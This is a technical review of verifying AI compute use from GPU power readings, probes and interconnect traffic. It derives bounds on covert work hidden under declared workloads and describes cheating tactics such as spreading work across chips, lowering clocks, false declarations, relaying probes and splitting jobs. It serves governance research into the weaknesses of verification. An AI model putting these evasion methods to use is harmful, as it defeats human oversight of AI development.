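Baker and colleagues had earlier suggested estimating total operations by multiplying measured power by the chip's operations per watt. The verifier would infer that efficiency from temperature, cooling, wear and reference measurements, assuming that the user runs the chip about as fast as its power and temperature limits allow. They acknowledged that honest users sometimes have reasons to run it more slowly, such as answering requests quickly, and that the verifier might learn only a "menu of options", with a different operation count for each type of work.

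A menu of workloads consistent with each reading leaves room for cheating even if every entry is correct. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's reading is consistent with 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's with 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually ran 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, so it has the declared results and has done an equal amount of covert work. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only claims that assign jobs to servers efficiently, which would rule out this claim.

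### Deriving the hidden-compute bound

The hidden-compute bound β is the largest amount of covert work consistent with a power reading, expressed as a fraction of what the chip could do in the declared format. Kimpson and colleagues derive it from two limits. Covert work has to fit within both the energy the verifier cannot account for and the time the declared work leaves free.

The table defines the symbols for one chip observed for a time T. The example values are rounded and roughly the size of those that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100.

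| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C_dec | Number of declared operations | Chosen by the operator |
| C_cov | Number of covert operations | Unknown to the verifier |
| C_max | Most operations the chip could complete in time T in the declared format | 300 trillion a second × T |
| h | Declared utilisation, C_dec / C_max | Chosen by the operator |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2 pJ and 1 pJ |
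| r_cov | Lowest energy per covert operation | 0.5 pJ |
| ΔE_0 | Highest overhead energy minus the lowest | 30 watts × T |
| γ | Peak rate of the covert format divided by that of the declared format | 2 |

The chip's total energy E is the sum of three parts:

E = (energy per declared operation × C_dec) + (energy per covert operation × C_cov) + overhead energy

The verifier measures only the energy E. If the declaration is honest, E can be at most r_hi × C_dec plus the highest overhead, so the verifier raises an alarm only when E exceeds that total. The verifier checks for high readings because covert work can only add energy.

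A cheating operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_lo, and keeps the overhead at its lowest. That frees (r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE_0 joules, which the operator can spend on covert operations at r_cov each. Dividing by r_cov gives the number of covert operations, and dividing again by C_max gives the energy limit:

β_en(h) = h (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔE_0 / (r_cov C_max)

With the example values this is 2h + 0.2. It rises with h because more declared work uses more energy, which gives the operator more room to hide undeclared work.

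The second limit is capacity. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h for covert work. The covert format runs γ times as fast as the declared one, so the limit is (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply at once, and the bound is the smaller of them:

β(h) = min[β_en(h), (1 − h)γ]

| Declared utilisation h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound β(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
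| 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

At 45% utilisation, the declared work runs at 135 trillion operations a second. The verifier has to allow 270 watts for it, but the operator chooses data that needs only 135 watts. The spare 135 watts, plus 30 from the overhead, can power 330 trillion eight-bit operations a second. The chip also has time for that many, because it can do 600 trillion a second and is free 55% of the time. A bound above 1 means the chip could hide more operations than it could have performed in the declared format in the whole period.

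The worst case lies where the two limits cross, since one rises with h and the other falls. If s is the slope of the energy limit and b is its value at h = 0, the crossing is at

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ), where β* = γ (s + b) / (s + γ)

If b is as large as γ, the overhead alone can hide enough operations to use the chip's full capacity, and the worst case moves to h = 0. Kimpson and colleagues put β* at 1.16 for the A100.

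An operator with many chips can choose h for each one. Suppose it has 100 chips and enough declared work to fill 45. If it packs the work onto 45 chips, those chips have no room for covert work, and each of the 55 idle chips can hide 0.2 of a chip's capacity, for a total of 11 chips' worth. If it spreads the work evenly, every chip is at the worst case, and together they can hide 110 chips' worth. This calculation assumes a separate reading and declaration for each chip, which a security die in every package could supply. Kimpson and colleagues leave open the general case of many chips that share power and cooling.

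Requiring operators to pack their work tightly would help, but honest operators couldn't fully comply. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly achieves around half of a chip's theoretical peak, which is close to the worst case in the example.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the operator can combine the least energy-intensive declared and covert work with the lowest overhead, all on one chip with one temperature and clock setting. A chip that computes throughout the period can't also have the overhead of a cold, idle one. Kimpson and colleagues ran real cheating schedules that hid up to 0.41, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The bound requires only that each added covert operation use at least r_cov of energy, so workloads needn't all follow the same straight line of power against operation rate.

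A verifier can narrow the gap between r_hi and r_lo by checking the declared work or rerunning it. Declarations don't cover covert work, so only a measurement that covers the whole chip, such as its voltage or clock, can raise r_cov. This is the strongest theoretical reason to put a voltage sensor on a security die as well as a current sensor. A die on the logic rail might also narrow the overhead range, because fans and other board components would not affect its reading.

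### The two assumptions

The bound depends on two assumptions in Kimpson and colleagues' threat model: the operator can't forge the meter's readings, and the declared work really ran. Without a trustworthy meter, only the capacity limit remains. At 10% declared utilisation, the example bound would then rise from 0.4 to 1.8. A partial failure also weakens the bound, because a hidden supply of 75 watts would power 150 trillion covert operations a second, or half of the chip's declared-format capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the power reading with the cooling equipment and the heat a site gives off.

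Even if the meter is sound, an operator can declare 135 trillion operations a second and perform none of them. The verifier still allows 270 watts for the declared work and 30 for uncertain overhead. Together, that is enough power for 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second, the chip's maximum in that format, and the bound rises from 1.1 to 2. Declaring a false format can also cause a large error, because measured energy per operation on the A100 varies about twofold within sixteen-bit arithmetic and about 25-fold across all the formats tested.

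A power reading can sometimes expose a false declaration. If the chip used less energy than the minimum the declared work needs, that work didn't run. But an operator can avoid this result by filling the time with covert work, which also uses energy. Other checks can be evaded too. Kimpson and colleagues point to a recent attack in which a "hollow" model, with weights that make the computation trivial, passes one kind of cryptographic proof of inference using little compute.

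### Why watching for longer doesn't help

Averaging over time reduces meter noise but not the ambiguity in energy per operation. Suppose each one-second reading has an independent random error of 10 watts. Averaging a day's 86,400 readings cuts the error to about 0.03 watts. In the example above, the operator at 45% utilisation still has 165 watts of slack in which to hide operations, because the slack comes from the range of honest explanations and would exist even with a perfect meter. The bound stays at 1.1, while covert operations accumulate at about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ per chip per day.

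Kimpson and colleagues allow for calibration errors, which don't average away either, by widening the ranges in the operator's favour.

### What a time-resolved trace might add

The bound uses only the total energy over the period, although a sensor would record power from moment to moment. Kimpson and colleagues allow the energy per operation and the overhead to vary freely within their ranges. An operator could therefore attribute any rise in power to higher overhead or to data that take more energy to process, so the moment-to-moment readings would not tighten the bound.

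Real chips have less freedom because their power can change only at a limited rate, the circuits that manage voltage and clock speed follow their own rules, and the operation rate can't exceed its peak. An operator that commits to a schedule in advance has even less. If it declared an hour idle and the power trace shows 300 watts for that hour, a low reading later in the day may balance the total but doesn't explain the 300 watts. Kimpson and colleagues expect a verifier who models these constraints to learn more from the trace than from its total, but they leave the calculation to future work.

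A trace can also show the rhythm of synchronous training, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models as a cycle of about one second. This cycle helps identify the type of work but is little help in estimating the number of operations, since a chip could keep the same rhythm and power while performing twice as many operations at half the energy each.

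## Laboratory measurements of energy per operation and the compute they could hide

Calculating the hidden-compute bound requires four measurements: the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, the lowest energy per covert operation, and the spread in overhead power. Kimpson and colleagues measured these on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020, and found a worst case of 1.16. They read energy use from the chip's counter through NVML, which was adequate in a laboratory where nobody was trying to falsify the readings. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the counter on this model, so the team allowed for a 5% error, which NVIDIA gives for the power readings of much older GPUs.

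### How much the energy per operation varied

In the main experiment, the team repeatedly multiplied pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices for about 1.5 seconds at a time. The operation count doesn't depend on the numbers in the matrices, so dividing the energy by it gives the energy per operation. The team tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The data ranged from all zeros to a pattern that flips every input bit from one number to the next. In one memory arrangement, the chip reused a single pair of matrices, which mostly stayed in its cache. In the other, it cycled through eight pairs and kept fetching them from the memory stacks.

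To isolate each factor, the team held the other two fixed and divided the highest energy per operation by the lowest.

| Factor | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit floating point to 8-bit integer) | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
| Memory arrangement | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage and clock | About 1.5 | Estimated from device physics |

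The three measured ratios multiply to 26.5. Measured energy per operation varied 24.8-fold, from 0.786 pJ for eight-bit integers that were all zero to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit floating point, so the factors combine roughly as the formula predicts. Within 16-bit floating point, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

Users can change the number format without changing the mathematics of their program. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared two ways of multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers on NVIDIA's newer GB200, one using the chip's 32-bit arithmetic and the other building the result from 16-bit multiplications. For matrices of 2,048 rows or more, the 16-bit method was about 40% more energy-efficient on average, according to the GPU's own power readings. Users could switch to it by setting one environment variable.

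The small effect of memory is specific to large matrix products, and running a chatbot for one user at a time is very different. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured an H100's energy per generated token (roughly a word or part of one) with the chip's own counter. Handling one request at a time used 43 to 47 times as much energy per token as handling 64 together. A model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token either way, so the average energy per operation must have differed by a similar factor. Most of the difference probably comes from overhead and time spent waiting for memory. If an operator declared one-at-a-time inference, the verifier would have to allow so much energy per operation that the energy limit would exclude very little.

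### Overhead and the energy of one extra operation

To find the range of overhead power, Kimpson and colleagues took five readings of an A100 in each of five idle states. The lowest, 62.9 watts, came before any program had started to use the GPU, and the highest, 96.2 watts, came just after a heavy job. Extending each end by 5% gave a range of 59.8 to 101.0 watts, which is 41.2 watts wide. The high reading was temporary, and using the median for each state would have cut the width to 23.9 watts. The team kept the peak because an operator could leave a chip in that state and the meter doesn't show which idle state it is reading. The H100 in *Inference for Reasoning Models* idled at about 69 watts, which is inside the A100's range, but a single reading doesn't show how much an H100's overhead can vary.

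The energies in the 60 combinations include a share of the overhead, so the team measured covert work separately. They filled 10-second windows with a fixed amount of declared sixteen-bit work, a varying number of additional matrix products, and idle time. The energy rose linearly with the number of additional operations, by 0.53 pJ per operation for eight-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for sixteen-bit floating point. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given figures 0.26 to 0.39 pJ higher.

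The bound uses the lower 95% confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, because the operator could hide more compute if each operation took less energy. The additional matrices contained only zeros. Useful covert work would need nonzero values, which take more energy to multiply.

### The bound with the measured values

The calculation assumes that the verifier can confirm the declared number format, so it uses only the sixteen-bit range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The A100's published peak in that format is 312 trillion operations a second, and γ is 2 for eight-bit covert work. The slope s of the energy limit and its starting value b are

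s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

and the worst case is

h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

At 42% utilisation, the declared work runs at about 131 trillion operations a second. The verifier has to allow 2.19 pJ for each operation, which comes to 287 watts, but the operator can do the work with 144 watts. The spare 143 watts and the 41 watts of uncertain overhead can power about 361 trillion eight-bit operations a second. The chip has just enough idle time to perform these extra operations, whose rate is 1.16 times its sixteen-bit peak.

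Kimpson and colleagues' matrix programs ran slower than the published peaks, particularly in the eight-bit format. At the speeds they achieved, the worst case falls to 0.91. At the published peaks, it is 0.66 if the covert work also has to use sixteen-bit numbers.

Real training may run below the worst-case utilisation. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that 608 training jobs run by one research group on H100s averaged 25% of the chips' peak, according to the training software. At that utilisation, the A100 figures give a bound of about 0.79.

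The team also tested whether a chip could hide work in practice. On another A100, they compared honest runs with runs that did the same declared work plus covert work, matching them in total energy. Every cheating run passed the verifier's energy test. The most covert work in any run was 0.41 of the chip's declared-format capacity, at a declared utilisation of 21.6%, where the bound is 0.72. The runs fell short of the bound because none reached all of the bound's worst-case values at once. At declared utilisations above about 24%, the covert work no longer fitted in the time available, so the team couldn't test the worst case at 42%. A better-optimised program might get closer to the bound.

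### How far the A100 figures apply

All of these numbers come from A100 GPUs. Three more cards gave values within 2 to 3% of the first, so differences between cards of the same model matter little. The evidence for other models is only indirect. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* notes that Gregersen and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with different data on an H100, a V100 and an RTX 6000. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which gives a method for calculating the energy of inference on H100s, uses 0.52 pJ per sixteen-bit operation and counts memory traffic separately at 11.68 pJ per bit. The 0.52 pJ figure is lower than the 0.77 pJ that Kimpson and colleagues measured on the A100, as expected for a newer chip. But the H100 figure is an input to a calculation, and the two figures include different parts of the chip.

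A meter on the power feed would also register voltage regulator losses and cooling power, which would widen the overhead range. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson has since recorded GPU current with an external probe, but to identify the type of work rather than the number of operations. Nobody appears to have repeated the energy-per-operation measurements with an external instrument or with one inside the package.

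The lack of clock control is a more serious gap. The computing cluster didn't let users fix the GPU's clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz throughout the 60 combinations. A real operator could lower the clock and voltage, which would reduce the energy of both declared and covert work. As a rough illustration, dividing 1.10 and 0.51 pJ by the estimated factor of 1.5 raises the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.5. This overstates the effect, because a chip at a lower voltage also runs more slowly and has less time to spare. Still, the 1.16 figure depends on knowing the clock speed.

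### How more information narrows the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then add information and assumptions one at a time, so each row of the table keeps everything in the rows above it. The last column multiplies the bound by the capacity of 10,000 A100s running for 90 days, which is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations (312 trillion operations per second × 10,000 × 7.8 million seconds).

| What the verifier adds | Condition | β* | Covert operations, 10,000 A100s for 90 days |
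|---|---|---|---|
| Power reading and declared format | Another method confirms that the declared work ran in that format | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Energy of the declared work, measured by rerunning it | The verifier knows the original clock speed and memory use, and the rerun's energy is accurate to 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| A higher minimum energy for covert work | Covert work takes at least as much energy as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
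| A narrower overhead range | The chip held a program and its data in memory throughout | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The paper gives no bound for many chips, so the last column is only an illustration. It assumes that every chip has its own meter and declaration and that the operator spreads its declared work to reach the worst case on each one. In the first row, the operator could hide 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, in about 32 days; in the last row, this would take about 21 months. A hidden training run of that size would also need the chips to exchange data, which a power bound does not account for.

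The verifier can remove most of the uncertainty about the declared work's energy by rerunning it with the same data on its own hardware and measuring the energy directly. The result depends on how closely that hardware matches the operator's. The 0.05 pJ error allowance is an assumption informed by the 2 to 3% differences between A100s. If different hardware raised the error to 0.2 pJ, the bound would be 0.54.

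Rerunning helps very little if the verifier doesn't know the original clock speed, because the operator may have run the work at a lower voltage. Suppose the rerun takes 2.19 pJ per operation and the original could have used 1.5 times less, or 1.46 pJ. The unexplained 0.73 pJ leaves a bound of about 0.99. Kimpson and colleagues likewise find that the bound stays near 1, so a second run would gain almost nothing over checking the work's number format. They considered clock readings certified by the chip, clocks locked by the data centre, and an antenna that picks up the clock's radio emissions, but judge that none is ready for use.

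The restriction on covert work accounts for the largest remaining drop. The team ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text with its weights converted to eight-bit integers. Each extra operation took 2.54 or 3.21 pJ in two versions with different amounts of sixteen-bit arithmetic, compared with 0.53 pJ for multiplying zeros. A spare joule is therefore enough for about a fifth as many operations. Two versions of one layer can't establish the minimum energy per operation for all useful work, and the operator could choose work that uses less. Kimpson and colleagues call the result a conditional case study, and the 0.071 and 0.059 figures aren't guarantees.

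Kimpson and colleagues also assume that covert training would have to use sixteen-bit numbers, since they don't consider eight-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model. This assumption lowers the bound to 0.66 without reruns and 0.23 with them. It may be reasonable for the A100, whose fast matrix circuits have no eight-bit floating-point format, but newer chips have one. Pedersen and colleagues describe about 30 days of training on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that mixed sixteen-bit, eight-bit and four-bit floating-point numbers. The theoretical peak for four-bit work on those chips is four times the sixteen-bit peak, which would raise γ from 1 to 4.

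The final restriction excludes the overhead of a cold, unused chip. A chip with a program and data in memory draws more power, so the lower end of the overhead range rises and the range's width falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the 0.059 bound. A trusted reading of the overhead would halve the bound to about 0.030.

### Whether a security die could supply the missing readings

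A security die that read voltage, clock speed and separate power rails might make reruns useful. This is an inference from the A100 results, because nobody has tested such a die.

Voltage is the most valuable of these readings. Energy per operation scales with the square of voltage, so a 1% error in voltage gives a 2% error in energy. At 1.5 pJ per operation, that error is 0.03 pJ, within the 0.05 pJ allowance. The die would need to take readings frequently because accelerators often change their settings. Pedersen and colleagues saw an H100's clock vary between about 1,201 and 1,558 megahertz during one steady matrix multiplication.

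A voltage record would not show which work was running at a given moment. An operator could do the declared work at a low voltage and the covert work at a high one, then claim the opposite. The verifier would rerun the declared work at the high voltage and overestimate the energy it had used. Requiring one fixed voltage for the whole job would prevent this, but would reduce efficiency somewhat.

Knowing the clock speed would also tighten the capacity limit, if the compute die's designer provided a trustworthy clock signal. A chip held at half its top clock speed can perform at most half as many operations per second, so it has less capacity for covert work.

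Separate rails would add little for large matrix products, where memory changed the energy by only 4%. They would matter more for inference with few simultaneous requests, where memory uses a larger share of the power. They also wouldn't measure overhead directly, because a rail sensor reads arithmetic and leakage together. The die could record the rail's power when the chip is idle, but leakage changes with temperature and voltage once work starts.

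Even with perfect readings of all three, the verifier would have to rerun the declared work to reach 0.34, and could go lower only by making assumptions about the covert work.

### Estimates with a cooperative operator

Operation counts are much easier to estimate when nobody is trying to mislead the estimator. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, wanted to find wasted capacity across the company's own GPUs. Their method uses two of the chip's counters and doesn't use power:

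share of peak rate = (share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are busy) × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

They tested it on H100 and GB200 GPUs with 500 matrix multiplications of random shape for each number format. The hardware works in fixed-size tiles and fills gaps with zeros, so it performs more operations than the mathematics requires. With a correction for this, the estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true rate in 95 to 100% of the tests, depending on the chip and the format.

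On the 608 training jobs, the counters and the training software differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the software. For a job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% of peak and the counters showed 26%. The software used too large a size for part of the model, so it counted about three times as many operations as the job performed. With the mistake corrected, it reported 18%. An honest operator could make the same error in a declaration to a verifier, who would then allow about three times as much energy as the work needed.

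The method gives a share of the peak rate, not a number of operations. At full rate, an H100 performs 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second or 1,978 trillion eight-bit ones, and the counters don't distinguish the two. A cheating operator could also falsify the counters. A security die that read the clock would supply only one of the formula's two inputs.

One researcher estimated training operations from power on much smaller machines, using programs that imitate language-model training on made-up text. The estimator subtracts idle and overhead energy from the total and divides the rest by an energy per operation learned from jobs with known operation counts. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small development computer with a GPU, an estimator that also used a reading of memory activity had an average error of 4.5% over 21 kinds of job.

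The same researcher then used a pair of linked V100s, data-centre GPUs released in 2017. Over 88 kinds of training job, the median error was 12.9% with board power alone. Adding memory and interconnect activity to the formula raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three readings had a median error of 10.4%.

These errors would be acceptable for checking honest reports against a threshold as coarse as 10²⁵. But the tests were easy in that each used a single number format, which removes the factor that mattered most on the A100, and included only jobs that kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time.

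The researcher also acted as a cheating operator on the V100s. Jobs with unusual settings raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst one made the estimate 41% too low. A monitoring program meant to detect when jobs began and ended could also be made to count one job as four. The rules excluded any strategy that more than doubled the GPU time, and one person designed both the estimator and the attacks. A determined operator without these limits could probably evade monitoring more effectively.

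### Probing for spare capacity

Covert work needs spare capacity, so a verifier could try to fill that capacity with its own work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested probes of this kind in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle based on fresh random numbers and times the answer, which takes longer if other work is using the same circuits. In one type of puzzle, the GPU searches for numbers that produce a particular kind of hash (a fingerprint of data), which exercises its memory and general-purpose circuits. In another, it computes a long chain of squarings that has to run in order. In a third, it multiplies large random matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work.

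Freivalds' algorithm lets a verifier check a matrix product with far less work than the GPU did to compute it. The verifier multiplies both sides of the equation AB = C by a random vector and compares the results. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, the full product takes about 70 trillion operations and one round of checking takes about 6 billion. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds.

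On an H100, running a language model alongside the matrix puzzle delayed the puzzle's answers, and larger models delayed them more. The hash puzzle showed the same pattern on a T4, a smaller GPU. But the continuous probes used noticeable power and memory, and most slowed the language model.

The memory probe has less overhead. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to free space, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. In the test, a 72-billion-parameter model displaced some of the data and caused a visible delay. The probe used negligible power and barely affected the model's speed, but it also leaves the declared work without most of the memory. It would not detect covert work small enough to fit in the remaining space.

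Compute probes lower the capacity limit in the bound. If declared work takes up 42% of an A100 and the verifier's matrix puzzles take another 40%, 18% of the time is left for covert work, so β can be at most 0.36 instead of 1.16. This is an inference from combining the two papers. The puzzles would use capacity that could otherwise go to useful work, and they would add energy that the verifier would have to estimate as carefully as the energy of the declared work.

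The probes are less reliable than this arithmetic implies. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds, report no false-alarm or miss rates, and don't claim that the probes prove what the GPU was doing. A late answer shows that something else was running, but declared work also causes delays, so the verifier would need to know how much delay to expect.

Kimpson and colleagues object that the probes run on hardware the operator controls. The operator could pass the puzzles to another GPU, and the fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues use to detect this identifies only the GPU's model. Their method therefore accepts answers from an identical GPU, which would be a serious weakness if the operator had undeclared GPUs of that model. A security die might help by sending short puzzles from inside the package and rejecting answers slow enough to have come from another GPU. At its peak rate, an A100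 needs about 55 microseconds to compute a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix product, so even a 20-microsecond detour would be a large delay by comparison. The die would still need the GPU's clock speed, because a GPU that had slowed down would also answer late even if it did the work itself.

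## What interconnect traffic says about the work being done

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so a security die on the links between them could gather evidence that a power sensor can't. It could record how many bytes move, when they move and where they go without reading the data.

### What a die could count on each link

A security die could count reads and writes on the memory interface and record their addresses. It could also count the bytes sent to each neighbouring accelerator over NVLink. PCIe leads to the network card, which divides the data into packets and addresses them to other machines. A monitor in the network card would have packet sizes and final destinations, but a die inside the package might record only that the accelerator sent data to the card.

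The traffic on a link also differs from the payload, which is the data a program needs to exchange. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes software at ByteDance that cuts large messages into fragments and lets several logical connections share one physical connection. A monitor would have to work out where each message begins and ends. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) separates the payload from the traffic on the wire, which also depends on the exchange algorithm and the network's layout.

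A monitor further from the chips records less of their traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Those taps would miss all traffic between chips on the same site, including all the chip-to-chip traffic of a training run that fits on one site.

### How training and inference move data

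A language model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, might have 80 layers and represent each token internally as a vector of 10,000 numbers.

Developers usually train such a model with data parallelism, running several copies at once, each on its own group of chips and its own batch of text. Each copy computes a gradient, which has one number per parameter indicating how that parameter should change. The copies then average their gradients, so each sends a payload of 100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes (GB) and receives as much back. Ring all-reduce, a common exchange method, moves up to twice the payload.

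A model this large also has to be split across chips. In tensor parallelism, the chips share the work of every layer and combine their partial results twice per layer. Each exchange carries a 20-kilobyte (KB) vector per token, so 160 exchanges carry 3.2 megabytes (MB) per token. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a run of consecutive layers, and only one 20 KB vector per token crosses each boundary. Training and inference use both methods, but training also sends gradients backwards through the same links. An inference pipeline sends data forwards, except that each finished token returns to the first chip.

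Inference has two phases. Prompt processing handles many tokens together, so it can read the weights from memory once for thousands of them. Token generation produces one token at a time for each user and rereads the weights each time, so memory speed usually limits it. During both phases the chips store intermediate results for earlier tokens, called the cached attention state. Some services run the two phases on different chips and have to send this cache from the prompt-processing chips to the token-generation chips. In the example, the cache could take 3.2 MB per token, or 32 GB for a 10,000-token prompt. Many models share parts of the cache between calculations, which might cut the total to about 4 GB.

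| Traffic | Link | Size in the example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange | Network between groups | 200 GB each way per step | All groups at once, at regular intervals |
| Tensor parallelism | Chip to chip | 3.2 MB per token | 160 short exchanges in each forward pass |
| Pipeline parallelism | Chip to chip or network | 20 KB per token | Forwards in inference, both ways in training |
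| Prompt processing | Memory | 200 GB of weights for each batch of prompts | Heavy arithmetic between reads |
| Token generation | Memory | 200 GB of weights for each new token per user | Continuous reading, little output |
| Cached attention state | Network or chip to chip | 4 to 32 GB per long prompt | One-way burst for each request |

### Gradients against text

If a training step takes 10 seconds, each copy of the model sends 20 GB of gradients a second. If an inference server runs the same model on eight chips and generates 5,000 tokens a second for all its users, it sends out 20 KB a second, at about 4 bytes of text per token. That is a millionth of what the training copy sends.

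Scher and Thiergart calculated the gap between training and inference traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta trained in groups of 128 H100s. With a step every 6.2 seconds, each group would send about 131 GB of gradients a second. The same group doing inference would need to receive at most 85 KB of tokens a second, about 1.5 million times less. They derived both figures from published training and inference speeds, and scaled the inference speed up from a test on 16 GPUs.

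The gap shrinks once a die counts the traffic within the inference server. At 3.2 MB per token and 5,000 tokens a second, each of the eight chips exchanges about 16 GB a second with the others. If 32 chips hold each training copy, one chip's share of the gradient exchange is only about 0.6 GB a second. A die that only added up bytes would record about 25 times as much traffic from the inference chip as from the gradient exchange. But the 32 training chips also exchange partial results with each other, so total traffic could easily be similar for training and inference.

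The million-fold difference therefore appears only in traffic that leaves a group, so a die would have to separate that traffic from traffic within the group. Sending cached attention state between groups can narrow the difference. A service that sends one 4 GB cache to another group each second generates a fifth as much traffic as the training copy's gradients.

Scher and Thiergart list other differences in communication, but with more doubts:

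- Data in an inference pipeline can flow in one direction only. Enforcing this would probably require custom network equipment, and they don't know how easily an operator could get around it.
- The start of a training run can cause a jump in traffic on many chips at once. An operator could add servers gradually to avoid this.
- Traffic between chips in one server reveals how they divide the work, but both training and inference divide it.
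- Training uses thousands of chips for a long time. A state that controls all the chips could present one large job as many small ones.

They also suggest watching for changes to the weights in memory, though they are unsure how to do so reliably. A die on the memory interface would be well placed to do this. The example model's optimiser update rewrites 200 GB of weights every 10 seconds, while inference writes mainly to the cache and does not change the weights. The die would have to monitor about 3 terabytes (TB) of traffic a second on an H100 and identify which addresses hold weights, which the operator's software decides.

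### From bytes to operations

Traffic gives only a rough estimate of operations because the ratio of operations to traffic varies enormously. A language model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about six in training because it also calculates the gradient. The table applies these figures to the 100-billion-parameter model and assumes that each copy processes 200,000 tokens per step in training.

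| Traffic counted | Approximate operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Weights read from memory, one user at a time | 1 |
| Weights read from memory, 64 users together | 64 |
| Partial results exchanged among eight inference chips | 8,000 |
| Gradients exchanged after every step | 600,000 |
| Gradients exchanged after every 500 steps | 300 million |
| Text sent to users | 50 billion |

The operator can change the ratio of operations to traffic. Doubling the number of tokens in each training step doubles the operations without adding gradient traffic. Multiplying the same small matrices repeatedly can keep a chip at full speed with almost no traffic, because the data stays in its cache. A verifier who knows the model, the batch size and how the chips divide the work could estimate operations from traffic fairly well, but most of that information would come from the operator.

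### What the flexHEG guarantee processor would observe

In the flexHEG technical report, Petrie and Aarne use traffic mainly to identify which accelerators are cooperating. They point out that each one may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication when examined alone. Data and instructions would enter the accelerator only through their interlock, so the guarantee processor could monitor that flow without trusting the accelerator's internal workings.

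The operator would first declare which accelerators may communicate. Each guarantee processor would create an encryption key for its outgoing data and share the key only with the approved recipients. An outside authority might also need to approve the connections, and could limit their bandwidth or duration. This would give the verifier a map of the cluster as well as byte counts.

To count operations across the cluster, each guarantee processor would keep a list of the operations performed by each accelerator that has contributed to its data. It would attach the list to everything it sends, and the recipient would compare it with its own list and keep the higher of the two counts for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and returns the answer. If each kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own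 2,000 and count 5,000. With separate counts, A gets the correct total, 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 MB.

Interconnect traffic shows which accelerators' operations to add together, but not how many operations each one performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting each accelerator's count from performance counters, the code it runs or its power use. If the counts come from power use, the hidden-compute bound still applies to each of them.

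An operator could try to avoid a limit by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to vouch for such data or delay it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay at each restart, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder separate clusters that secretly train one model in parallel, but newer training methods make this less likely.

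### Traffic in real systems

Published traces show that the traffic of large training runs is regular. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyses a trace from a real run that trained an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s. The trace contained 65,870 contention patterns (sets of data flows that overlap in time, together with the links they use), but only 1,488 were distinct, so about 98% were repeats. The paper is about faster simulation and doesn't compare training with inference. *RDMACell* (2026), which proposes a way to spread traffic over a network, describes training traffic as bursts of very large flows.

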